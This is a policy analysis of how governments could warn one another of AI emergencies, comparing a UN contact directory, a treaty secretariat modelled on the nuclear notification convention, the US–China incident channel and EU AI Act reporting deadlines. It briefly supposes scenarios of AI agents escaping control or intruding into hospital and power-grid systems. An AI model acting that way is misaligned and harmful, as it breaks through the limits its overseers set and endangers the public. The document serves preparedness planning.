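A government joins the directory by nominating a diplomatic contact, a technical one or both. The UN's disarmament office keeps the list on a restricted website. If Ghana traced an attack to servers in Peru, its officials would look up the Peruvian contacts and get in touch with them directly. The technical staff would compare evidence, while the diplomats could make clear that Ghana was asking for help and not accusing Peru of the attack. The directory has no operations centre, and nobody at the UN assesses such messages or sends them to other countries.

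Twice a year the disarmament office sends the contacts a test message, called a ping, and asks them to reply, which reveals dead addresses and officials who have changed jobs. By the middle of 2025 more than 110 states had nominated someone. That is well over half of the UN's members, but dozens were still missing from the directory. Joining is voluntary, and nominating a contact doesn't guarantee a quick answer, as the Budapest network found. An AI directory would therefore need timed tests at night and at weekends.

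The working group finished in July 2025, and states agreed to replace it with a permanent body, usually called the Global Mechanism. This body began work in 2026 and is responsible for the directory. But it also decides by consensus, so one state can block an improvement that all the others want.

The simplest way to use the directory for AI would be to ask each country to add a third contact, for AI incidents. The office already has the website and the test routine, and small states would not have to maintain a second system. But because the directory exists to calm disputes between states, a foreign ministry that gets a call through it about a company's runaway agent might take the call as an accusation. A short form with a box for "suspected accident" would help.

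### Truby's case for a UN coordinator

In the TIME article *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, wants the UN to do much more than keep a list. He argues that governments already have most of the legal tools they need and should agree in advance how to use them. He points to the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules for declaring health emergencies, the treaties on nuclear accidents, and the police networks with contacts on duty day and night.

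His plan defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and that no single country could cope with, including cases where people only suspect that AI is involved. Governments would then agree on triggers and a severity scale, name a global coordinator, and link their reporting systems so that information moves in minutes. They would also prepare ways to communicate if the internet fails, such as authenticated radio messages, and decide beforehand which AI services to slow down and which infrastructure to switch to manual control. Each country would name a contact point that works at all hours.

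Truby gives several reasons for putting the service within the UN. AI emergencies won't stop at an alliance's borders, and rival coalitions would otherwise duplicate one another's work. The UN could help countries that have little technical capacity. It would also add legitimacy and legal limits when governments use extraordinary powers over networks that billions of people depend on.

The argument about legitimacy is persuasive for shutdowns, which can do serious damage themselves. A small country is more likely to accept a request to disconnect a cloud service if the request comes from an organisation the country belongs to. The definition works less well as a trigger for alerts. In the first hour of an attack on hospitals, nobody knows whether the affected country will be able to cope, and by the time it clearly can't, the best moment to warn others has passed. The coordinator should be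 able to send alerts at a lower threshold and reserve Truby's definition for measures such as shutdowns.

He also insists that his plan needs no new "super agency". But two of his main examples, the WHO and the nuclear accident treaties, rely on organisations with their own specialists and permanent budgets. The UN has no equivalent for AI, and the article does not specify which office would provide the coordinator. Someone would have to hire the duty officers even if they worked in an existing building.

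The Centre for International Law, NUS's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* describes a second TIME article, in which Truby calls for a single authorised channel for communication and containment if an AI system far more capable than people escapes their control. Having one official sender would avoid the kind of contradictory advice that confused people during the Kamchatka tsunami. A single channel would also give attackers a single target, so the backup radio from his first article would be essential.

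### Could a UN host work in practice?

Many doubts about the UN concern its pace. The Stimson Center notes that many of the UN's deliberative processes date from the era of telegrams. According to the Chatham House paper, open, consensus-based forums would probably also be too slow for an AI emergency, although they could help prepare for one by agreeing on common language. But if the duty officer has standing permission to send alerts, member states need to reach consensus only on founding the service. The main danger is in those founding negotiations. The cyber directory took about three years from the start of the working group in 2021, and it gives the UN no power to send anything. States that fear embarrassment might demand a right to approve alerts in exchange for their agreement, and accepting that would defeat the purpose of the service.

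Money is also scarce. Resolution 79/325 requires the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", and the UN's regular budget for 2026, at $3.45 billion, was about 7% smaller than the year before. A round-the-clock desk would cost about $3 million a year, less than 0.1% of that budget. The UN could afford it, but members often pay late, and an emergency desk can't close when cash runs short. The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily to the Panel and the Dialogue, and these contributions must be public. A similar fund could support a desk, provided it took no money from frontier developers, whose incidents the desk would have to report.

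American hostility is harder to overcome. In the week of the Council meeting, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported. The Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members. If Washington told American companies not to send notifications to the UN, the host would lose its most important sources. OpenAI and Anthropic might want to cooperate, but the administration's request to withhold models from the British institute shows how quickly it can intervene.

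The United States might still agree to a UN alert service. Kratsios objected to a global regulatory scheme, but a service such as a phone directory wouldn't regulate anyone. The United States also helped design the cyber directory and sends tsunami warnings through a UN system. In September it was discussing a notification system for AI incidents with China, so it evidently sees some value in warnings. But this doesn't show that it would trust a UN office with confidential reports about its own companies. A UN service should therefore start with contacts and general alerts, which require less trust.

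Resolution 79/325 confines the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, so a desk attached to either of them would face the same problem as Interpol whenever an agent might have come from a foreign army. The restriction does not apply to the rest of the UN. Guterres spoke to the Council in November about AI in targeting and nuclear command, and the cyber directory is already part of the UN's work on international security. The desk could sit with the Secretary-General's crisis centre or the disarmament office and warn of the effects of an attack without saying who launched it. Governments would still hide accidents involving their own weapons, whichever office hosted the desk.

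The remaining problem is the shortage of specialists. The Panel's experts have other jobs, and the resolution bars UN employees from joining it. The Chatham House paper favours the institute network for crisis response teams. A UN desk could ask the institutes for an opinion, but China, which is outside the network, would have reason to doubt the answer. The desk would need at least one Chinese laboratory on its call list, and a rule that recipients see any disagreement between the experts. Even then, it would rely on other organisations to make the most difficult judgement within an hour.

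Governments have two chances to settle the mandate at the UN. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must hold consultations between governments on priorities for AI governance. The General Assembly can then reconsider the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue at its session that opens in September 2027. Governments that want a UN role could use the consultations to propose AI contact points and a trial of timed calls, so that the Assembly would have some results when it decides.

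## What would a new treaty secretariat add?

A UN desk could start work without a new treaty, but no state would have to tell it anything. A treaty could require states to send notifications and create a permanent staff to receive them. Governments can agree on such a treaty within months if it requires little of them, as they did after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986. Most people who want an AI treaty want a much larger one, and their plans mention emergencies only briefly.

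### What a treaty can supply

The closest model is the nuclear Early Notification Convention (Centre for International Law, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). If an accident may spread dangerous radiation across a border, the state where it happened must "forthwith" notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That state sends the data it has and adds more later. The IAEA must then inform all the other parties. The IAEA and every party must each have a contact point that is always available.

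Before 1986, countries had only voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union had helped to write them, but it still took nearly three days to disclose Chernobyl, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). When reporters asked what the convention would have changed, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". But the head of the Soviet delegation said his government had not realised the contamination would cross its borders. If so, the obligation might not have helped, because it applies only once a government recognises a danger to other countries. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by listing events that states must always report, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital network.

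A treaty can also give the secretariat legal personality, so it can hire staff and sign contracts in its own name. The institute network can't do this, so each member would need its own confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. Privileges and immunities would protect the secretariat's files from seizure by national courts, and its duty officers from lawsuits by companies whose share price fell after an alert. The UN and the OECD already have both protections, so a treaty would add less for them than for the institutes.

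Funding would also be steadier. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty divides its organisation's costs according to the UN scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). On the current UN scale, the United States would pay about $660,000 of an alert desk's $3 million annual cost, China about $600,000 and the poorest states $30 each. If the two largest contributors stayed out, the other members would each pay roughly 70% more.

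Finally, a treaty can give members a right to ask questions. Under the nuclear convention, a state that has sent information must also answer an affected country's questions promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable". Nobody has an equivalent right to question a state that has kept quiet. The test ban treaty goes further and gives a state 48 hours to explain a suspicious event. That is too long for an AI emergency, but members could reasonably expect a government to reply within two hours, even if only to say that it doesn't know yet.

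### Three plans for an AI treaty or agency

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos) finds seven models for international AI bodies in the literature, including emergency response. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the number of proposed agreements is still growing. Alerts usually get little attention, as three proposals show.

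*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a treaty in stages. States would first agree on broad aims and set up a regular conference of members, then negotiate separate protocols, starting with one on safety. The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers, from those that need no global rules to those that nobody may build. It could involve five bodies: a political council, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, a joint laboratory and an adjudicator. None of them would be responsible for receiving or sending alerts. The structure could still be useful, because states could adopt a short notification protocol before they agree on the laboratory.

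Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international AI agency to support common standards for incident reporting and provide a trusted forum for sharing information on frontier risks. The forum comes closest to an alert service, although they don't mention a desk or a duty to notify. They would let a coalition of willing states, scientists, civil society groups and companies start work without a universal treaty. They argue that the United States and China "should not be permitted to hold the entire process hostage".

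In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at an International Dialogue on AI Safety in Venice agreed on a statement, which Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. It first recommends emergency preparedness agreements, along with an international body that brings together national AI safety authorities. States would register advanced models, disclose information about them and set tripwires, which are limits that trigger action when a model reaches them. The organisers' summary, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), also lists incident reporting and contingency plans among the commitments. It is encouraging that experts from rival countries could agree on an outline, but they were not negotiating for their governments, and they did not specify who would contact whom in an emergency.

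### Treaties that wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the United States and China will accept binding rules in normal times. They want governments to draft agreements now and adopt them when a crisis weakens the opposition. Negotiators would settle the scope, main duties and wording in advance, and leave the hardest questions about enforcement and cost for later. They would write the drafts in modules that could be matched to the crisis. The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016 on refrigerant gases, which an American-led group had drafted years before other countries were willing to adopt it.

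The paper tests the wider argument about crises on three cases:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08.** Central banks and finance ministries acted quickly with powers they already had. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. The paper counts this as a success, though poorer countries had little say in the new rules.
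- **WannaCry, 2017.** The ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reformed its crisis response, but there was little international change, which the paper attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared plan.
- **COVID-19.** Governments went their own ways despite the World Health Organization's emergency declaration, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The paper treats this as a warning that a global disaster can produce almost no lasting cooperation.

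These cases support the claim that existing institutions help, but they don't show much about ready-made treaties, because governments didn't adopt one in any of the three. COVID-19 is slight evidence against relying on a text, since binding health rules and a secretariat already existed. The Kigali Amendment shows that an early draft can save time, but no sudden disaster prompted its adoption. Chernobyl, which the paper discusses only briefly, is better evidence about ready-made treaties than any of the three.

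A treaty adopted during the first AI emergency would also come too late to help anyone warn of it, and the emergency might not bring governments together. The paper finds that crises lead to cooperation most readily when they hurt all the major powers equally, whereas an American model that shut down Chinese hospitals would probably lead to accusations. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that governments may adopt ill-considered measures in a sudden crisis. Having a draft ready would reduce that risk, but governments should try to adopt the notification duty before an emergency.

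### One month or thirty years

Treaties take very different lengths of time to become binding. The dates for the first four treaties below come from Watanabe's 1987 IAEA article, *Multilateral conventions*.

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | Any 3 |
| Assistance after nuclear accidents | 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 | Any 3 |
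| Protection of nuclear material | 1979 | February 1987 | Any 21 |
| Civil liability for nuclear damage | 1963 | 1977 | Any 5 |
| Nuclear test ban | 10 September 1996 | Not yet | All 44 on a list |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | December 2024 | Awaiting ratifications | Any 40 |

The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until all 44 listed states ratify it, so any one of them can block it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the list consists of members of the negotiating conference with nuclear power or research reactors. A total of 178 states have ratified, but only 35 of the 44, according to a declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The US Senate voted against the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and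 Non-Proliferation. An AI treaty that needed both the United States and China to take effect could stall in the same way.

A low threshold doesn't guarantee that a treaty takes effect quickly. The liability convention needed only five states and still took 14 years, probably because it dealt with who pays for damage. The two conventions of September 1986 had the same drafters and the same threshold, but the one on assistance took four months longer than the one on notification. The assistance convention gave foreign aid workers immunity from arrest and lawsuits, so many countries had to pass legislation before joining, while a government could join the notification convention by signature alone. This is a good reason to leave immunities out of an AI treaty and rely on those of an existing organisation.

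Preparation also mattered. The IAEA's board commissioned both drafts less than four weeks after Chernobyl, and experts from 62 countries finished them in five weeks, starting from guidelines the agency had published in 1984 and 1985. By contrast, the General Assembly commissioned the cybercrime convention in December 2019 and adopted it five years later, after long arguments over which crimes it should cover and how to protect human rights. A notification treaty can avoid most such arguments by leaving out criminal law.

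### A minimal treaty in six articles

An AI treaty could copy much of the nuclear convention. The deadlines in this sketch are suggestions, and governments would need to settle them through drills.

| Article | Main provision | Test it helps to meet |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty | A state notifies the secretariat within an hour of learning of a suspected AI emergency on its territory, and answers questions within two hours | Mandate, speed |
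| 2. Contact points | Each state keeps one on duty at all hours. The secretariat tests them without warning and publishes the response times | Speed |
| 3. Secretariat | The staff may send alerts, including unconfirmed ones, without any state's approval. They may consult outside specialists. Members share the cost on the UN scale | Mandate, neutrality, technical capacity |
| 4. Confidentiality | The sender may restrict logs and trade secrets, but not the warning itself or the advice on protection | Membership, speed |
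| 5. No admission of fault | Nobody may use a notification as evidence that the sender caused the harm or owes compensation | Membership, speed |
| 6. Review | Members meet every year and after each emergency. Any state may join, and leaving takes a year | Membership |

Article 4 would be stricter on the sender than Interpol's rules, which let a state stop the secretariat from forwarding a private message. Governments could still protect a company's secrets, but not if doing so left a neighbouring country at risk.

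The nuclear convention has no equivalent of Article 5, though one would have been useful. West European governments put their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation. A government that expects such a bill has a reason to delay its first message. Under Article 5, victims could still seek compensation, but they would have to prove their case with evidence other than that message.

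The treaty would help least with technical capacity, because money for experts doesn't guarantee that good ones will apply. Its reporting duty would also bind only governments, so members would still need national laws requiring companies to report to them.

### Delay, weak duties and missing powers

Even a short treaty needs time for parliaments to approve it. States can shorten the wait through provisional application, by promising to follow the treaty before they are formally bound. According to an IAEA record, China did this on the day the nuclear convention was adopted, citing the urgency of nuclear safety. Most countries with working nuclear power plants also said they would observe the convention immediately.

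Consensus may also produce a weak text. The 1986 conference rejected proposals to cover nuclear weapons and to require reports of smaller accidents. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". But the five recognised nuclear-weapon states separately promised to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour. Willing states could similarly agree a stricter AI protocol among themselves, covering near misses or military systems.

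Starting with willing states is less satisfactory if the United States or China is missing. Any three countries could bring the treaty into force, even if none of them is home to a frontier developer. In that case, the secretariat would receive reports mostly from victims. These could still warn the next target, but they would arrive later than reports from a developer's government. The nuclear convention is a somewhat hopeful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it on the first day, and it has since grown to 133 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

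A new secretariat could also duplicate the work of existing bodies. The nuclear convention avoided this by giving the secretariat's work to the IAEA. It also lets members keep separate arrangements with one another, so a similar AI treaty could coexist with the US–China incident channel. The test ban treaty has its own organisation, whose preparatory commission has built a worldwide detection system even though the treaty has not taken effect. Nuclear monitoring needed that investment, but an AI alert desk needs about a dozen people, so the better choice is a new treaty with a secretariat inside an existing organisation.

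## Is a direct channel between the United States and China enough?

The United States and China can warn each other without a treaty or a secretariat. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. Most frontier developers are based in those two countries, and the channel would be worth having even if no other alert service existed. But by mid-November neither government had said who would answer the calls, and the other 191 members of the United Nations are not part of the channel.

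### From Geneva to Shenzhen

According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi Jinping already seemed convinced of the need for an emergency line when American and Chinese leaders met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Delegations followed up in Geneva in May 2024. Four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* found very limited consensus and no agreement.

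The choice of delegates may have contributed. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, with the technical agencies in support. China seems to have seen the talks mainly as a way to steady its wider relationship with the United States. Later that year, in Peru, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

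The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, as Xinhua confirmed in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought talks could start within four to eight weeks (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*), but they took about four months to start.

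The first exchange was part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government proposed an incident line on 20 September, and the two presidents agreed to it at their summit in Washington on 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. It argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis.

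In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for joint work to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, but VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement released after the talks. An incident channel would need written terms, because its duty officers couldn't rely on a minister's recollection of what was agreed.

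### Two texts and two names

Each government published its own version of the September agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the American wording, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) contains the Chinese.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese Foreign Ministry, 26 September |
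|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technologies concerned "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't mention this. The difference is probably harmless, since the term is just the administration's name for AI. It could still cause trouble if an American official decided that a simple program that had disabled a hospital was not advanced enough to count as "super intelligence". A shared form could avoid the problem by listing types of event without using either "super intelligence"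 or "AI".

In both texts the governments agree only to establish a channel. They don't define an incident, promise to report one or set a deadline. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent later described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. This leaves open whether China could use it to report an American agent found on a Chinese server. China should be able to, because the victim may know about an incident first, as Hugging Face did in July.

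### What the governments have not announced

On 17 November, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. Reports from Shenzhen two days later named no contact offices and described no procedures.

It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still listed it as due that month. As of December 2026, the channel is an agreement in principle, with no public evidence that anyone has sent even a test message.

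A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the United States and China had left the details for November because time was short in September. The account's post, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists questions the two sides would need to settle, such as what counts as a major risk, how soon to report an incident and what information to share.

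### Who could answer at each end

The most detailed public proposal is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In these provisional recommendations, published after the May summit, they suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical help from the government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI. China's Foreign Ministry could be its counterpart, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator.

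The table compares these offices with other plausible ones.

| Possible office | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department, with CAISSI | Already runs the American end of a nuclear notification system | CAISSI is small and has lacked a permanent director |
| US Treasury | Bessent leads the dialogue | Also handles sanctions and trade disputes |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Direct access to the president | Its head also runs US intelligence |
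| Chinese Foreign Ministry | Used to dealing with the State Department | Lacks technical expertise |
| CAC | Technical knowledge and access to senior leaders | Is also a Communist Party body |
| Vice-Premier He Lifeng's trade team | He leads the dialogue for China | Also handles trade disputes |

The Super Intelligence Force is the newest of these. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Clayton's staff could get a warning to the president quickly, but Chinese officials would hesitate to send them technical details of a failure at a Chinese laboratory. The force would be more useful as a recipient of warnings inside the US government than as the office that China calls.

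The State Department is not neutral either. It and the Treasury both helped draft the chip restrictions that the US announced in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The department's main advantage is that it could copy the staffing of its nuclear centre, where a diplomat is in charge and the deputy is a military officer. For AI, Karson and Koh would give the deputy's job to someone from the testing centre.

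Much of the expertise will be outside whichever offices the governments choose. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the risks but only governments can manage a national crisis. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies first and adding formal procedures later. That order seems right, since even one tested phone number on each side would be an improvement.

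### What the channel would carry

Karson and Koh want a narrow, voluntary channel for technical facts about accidents, loss of control, stolen models and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Officials would use other channels for clearly hostile acts by either state, and would not use this one to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. Civilian agencies would run it and exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that the procedure was familiar when they needed it. Both governments would formally recognise the channel and leave room for other countries to join.

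Suppose an American developer discovers at 2 am Washington time, mid-afternoon in Beijing, that its agent has entered the control system of a Chinese power company. The developer calls the American desk, which tells the Chinese desk when the agent got in, which internet addresses it used and whether it is still running. The Chinese desk acknowledges the message and has the power company search its records for those addresses. The two desks stay in contact until the company has removed the agent.

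Existing lines between the United States and China are too slow for AI emergency alerts. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Karson and Koh, and neither it nor the leaders' hotline has AI specialists on hand.

Experts disagree about what should trigger a message. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Karson and Koh would similarly require an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A breach like the one at the Australian Medicare portal would meet only Triolo's test, but it could still be shared in the routine exchanges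 as an early warning.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She also says that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems. That rule is easier to apply in the first hour than the distinction between accidents and attacks, because officials may know which system is in danger but not whether anyone meant to attack it.

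The Chinese post proposes stronger enforcement than Karson and Koh, with consequences for a government that fails to report. Such a rule would be hard to apply because neither government could easily prove what the other had known. It would also give officials who had missed a deadline a reason to stay silent. A voluntary channel is a better start, provided that the two governments agree on examples of what they expect each other to report.

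### Why two countries might be enough

The main argument for relying on direct channels is that, if most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, a line between the two governments reaches the authorities most able to make a developer stop. Misunderstandings between these governments could also do the most damage. Xiao warns that each might mistake the other's technical failure for an attack and retaliate before learning the truth.

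Secrets are also safer when two governments share them than when 193 do. American officials might describe a flaw in an unreleased model to one Chinese office under agreed rules, but they would probably not tell every government about it.

The channel would also be quick and cheap to set up. It would need two desks, which could share staff with existing operations rooms, and the governments would not have to negotiate voting rights or contributions. Karson and Koh add that a small group has fewer competing political agendas. They recognise that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has in the past, but think this is less likely if both governments feel equally at risk.

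Both countries also have expertise to offer. Xiao points out that a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face.

### What a political quarrel could do

Past crises give good reason to doubt that someone would always answer a call on a direct channel. Karson and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. China left the military line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023.

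The AI channel has its own weakness because the dialogue grew out of trade talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The US tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond. If the truce collapses, the officials meant to set up the AI channel may stop speaking to one another.

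There are modest grounds for optimism about direct channels. A military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, just after the new chip restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protect sensitive information. However, the meetings had been scheduled earlier, when the presidents were on good terms, and a major AI incident could itself cause a dispute that closes the channel.

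The two governments could reduce the risk by separating the channel from the trade talks and promising in writing to keep it open if they suspend other contacts. They could also exchange a test message every day, so that they would discover a broken line before either had anything urgent to report. The memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries plan to sign might provide a backup.

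### An account that the other side cannot check

In the power company case, Chinese engineers could compare the American message with their own records and confirm when the agent got in. They could not confirm that the intrusion was an accident, because the instructions given to the agent would be on the developer's computers in the United States. Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November, writing that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

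Mistrust between the two countries is already high. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the United States, doubts China's claims that it knows little about the risks of the most advanced AI.

A warning can still be useful to a government that doesn't believe the explanation that comes with it. The Chinese engineers could block the addresses whatever they thought of American motives. The warning would also be some evidence of good faith, since an attacker would rarely help the victim stop the attack. That evidence would be weak if the attacker might be giving up one agent to protect another. Sharing the agent's full records would resolve more doubts, but it would also reveal what the model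 can do and where it fails.

Karson and Koh's rule against discussing blame would help keep the technical conversation going. But Chinese leaders would want to know immediately whether the intrusion was deliberate, so the two governments need to decide in advance who will take their call.

### Countries without a line

The Chinese government doesn't present the bilateral dialogue as enough. When a reporter asked in September whether it was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues, in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, that AI governance can't become a closed club of a few technological powers.

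Even if the US–China incident channel had been working perfectly in June 2026, Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach through it. The United States may well warn its allies, and China its partners, but nothing in the September agreement requires them to. The administration's attempt to keep new models from the British institute shows that even a close ally can't take American cooperation for granted. Countries with weaker ties to both powers would have less reason to expect a warning.

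Other governments could set up their own direct lines to Washington and Beijing. Including the US–China line, there would be 383, about twice as many as a central host would need. Australia could probably negotiate two good lines, but Samoa would have little to offer in return.

The two governments would also have to use all those lines in an emergency. If each call took two minutes, one American official would need more than six hours to warn the other 191 countries. A group message would be much faster, but whoever kept the list and handled the replies would in effect be the host.

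## What can the EU AI Office and other regional regulators contribute?

EU law already requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, a single body that acts for 27 countries. The Office can also fine companies that fail to report, which none of the other candidates could do. However, its reporting deadlines are measured in days, and EU law covers what companies must tell the Office in much more detail than what the Office may tell the rest of the world.

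### Deadlines of two to fifteen days

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Models with systemic risk are, broadly, the most capable ones.

The precise deadlines are in the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

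| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. In the Medicare case, a five-day limit counted from OpenAI's written record of the breach would have expired on 17 August, more than three weeks before the company's email.

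Even two days is too long for an emergency. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, also requires an early warning within 24 hours from the organisations it covers, so a shorter first deadline would have a precedent in EU law. The two-day limit also covers only a narrow set of incidents. For example, a hospital network that comes back after a day may not count as irreversibly disrupted.

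Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. That authority must then inform the Commission. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) says it wants these reports to match the OECD's framework where possible.

The Article 73 duty was due to start in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). But the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In practice, reporting should start on those dates. The postponement doesn't affect Article 55.

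### One report from first notice to final file

If a Californian developer discovers at 9 am on a Monday, Brussels time, that its agent has permanently destroyed the control software of a German power grid, its initial report under the code is due by 9 am on Wednesday. The Commission has published a template for such reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

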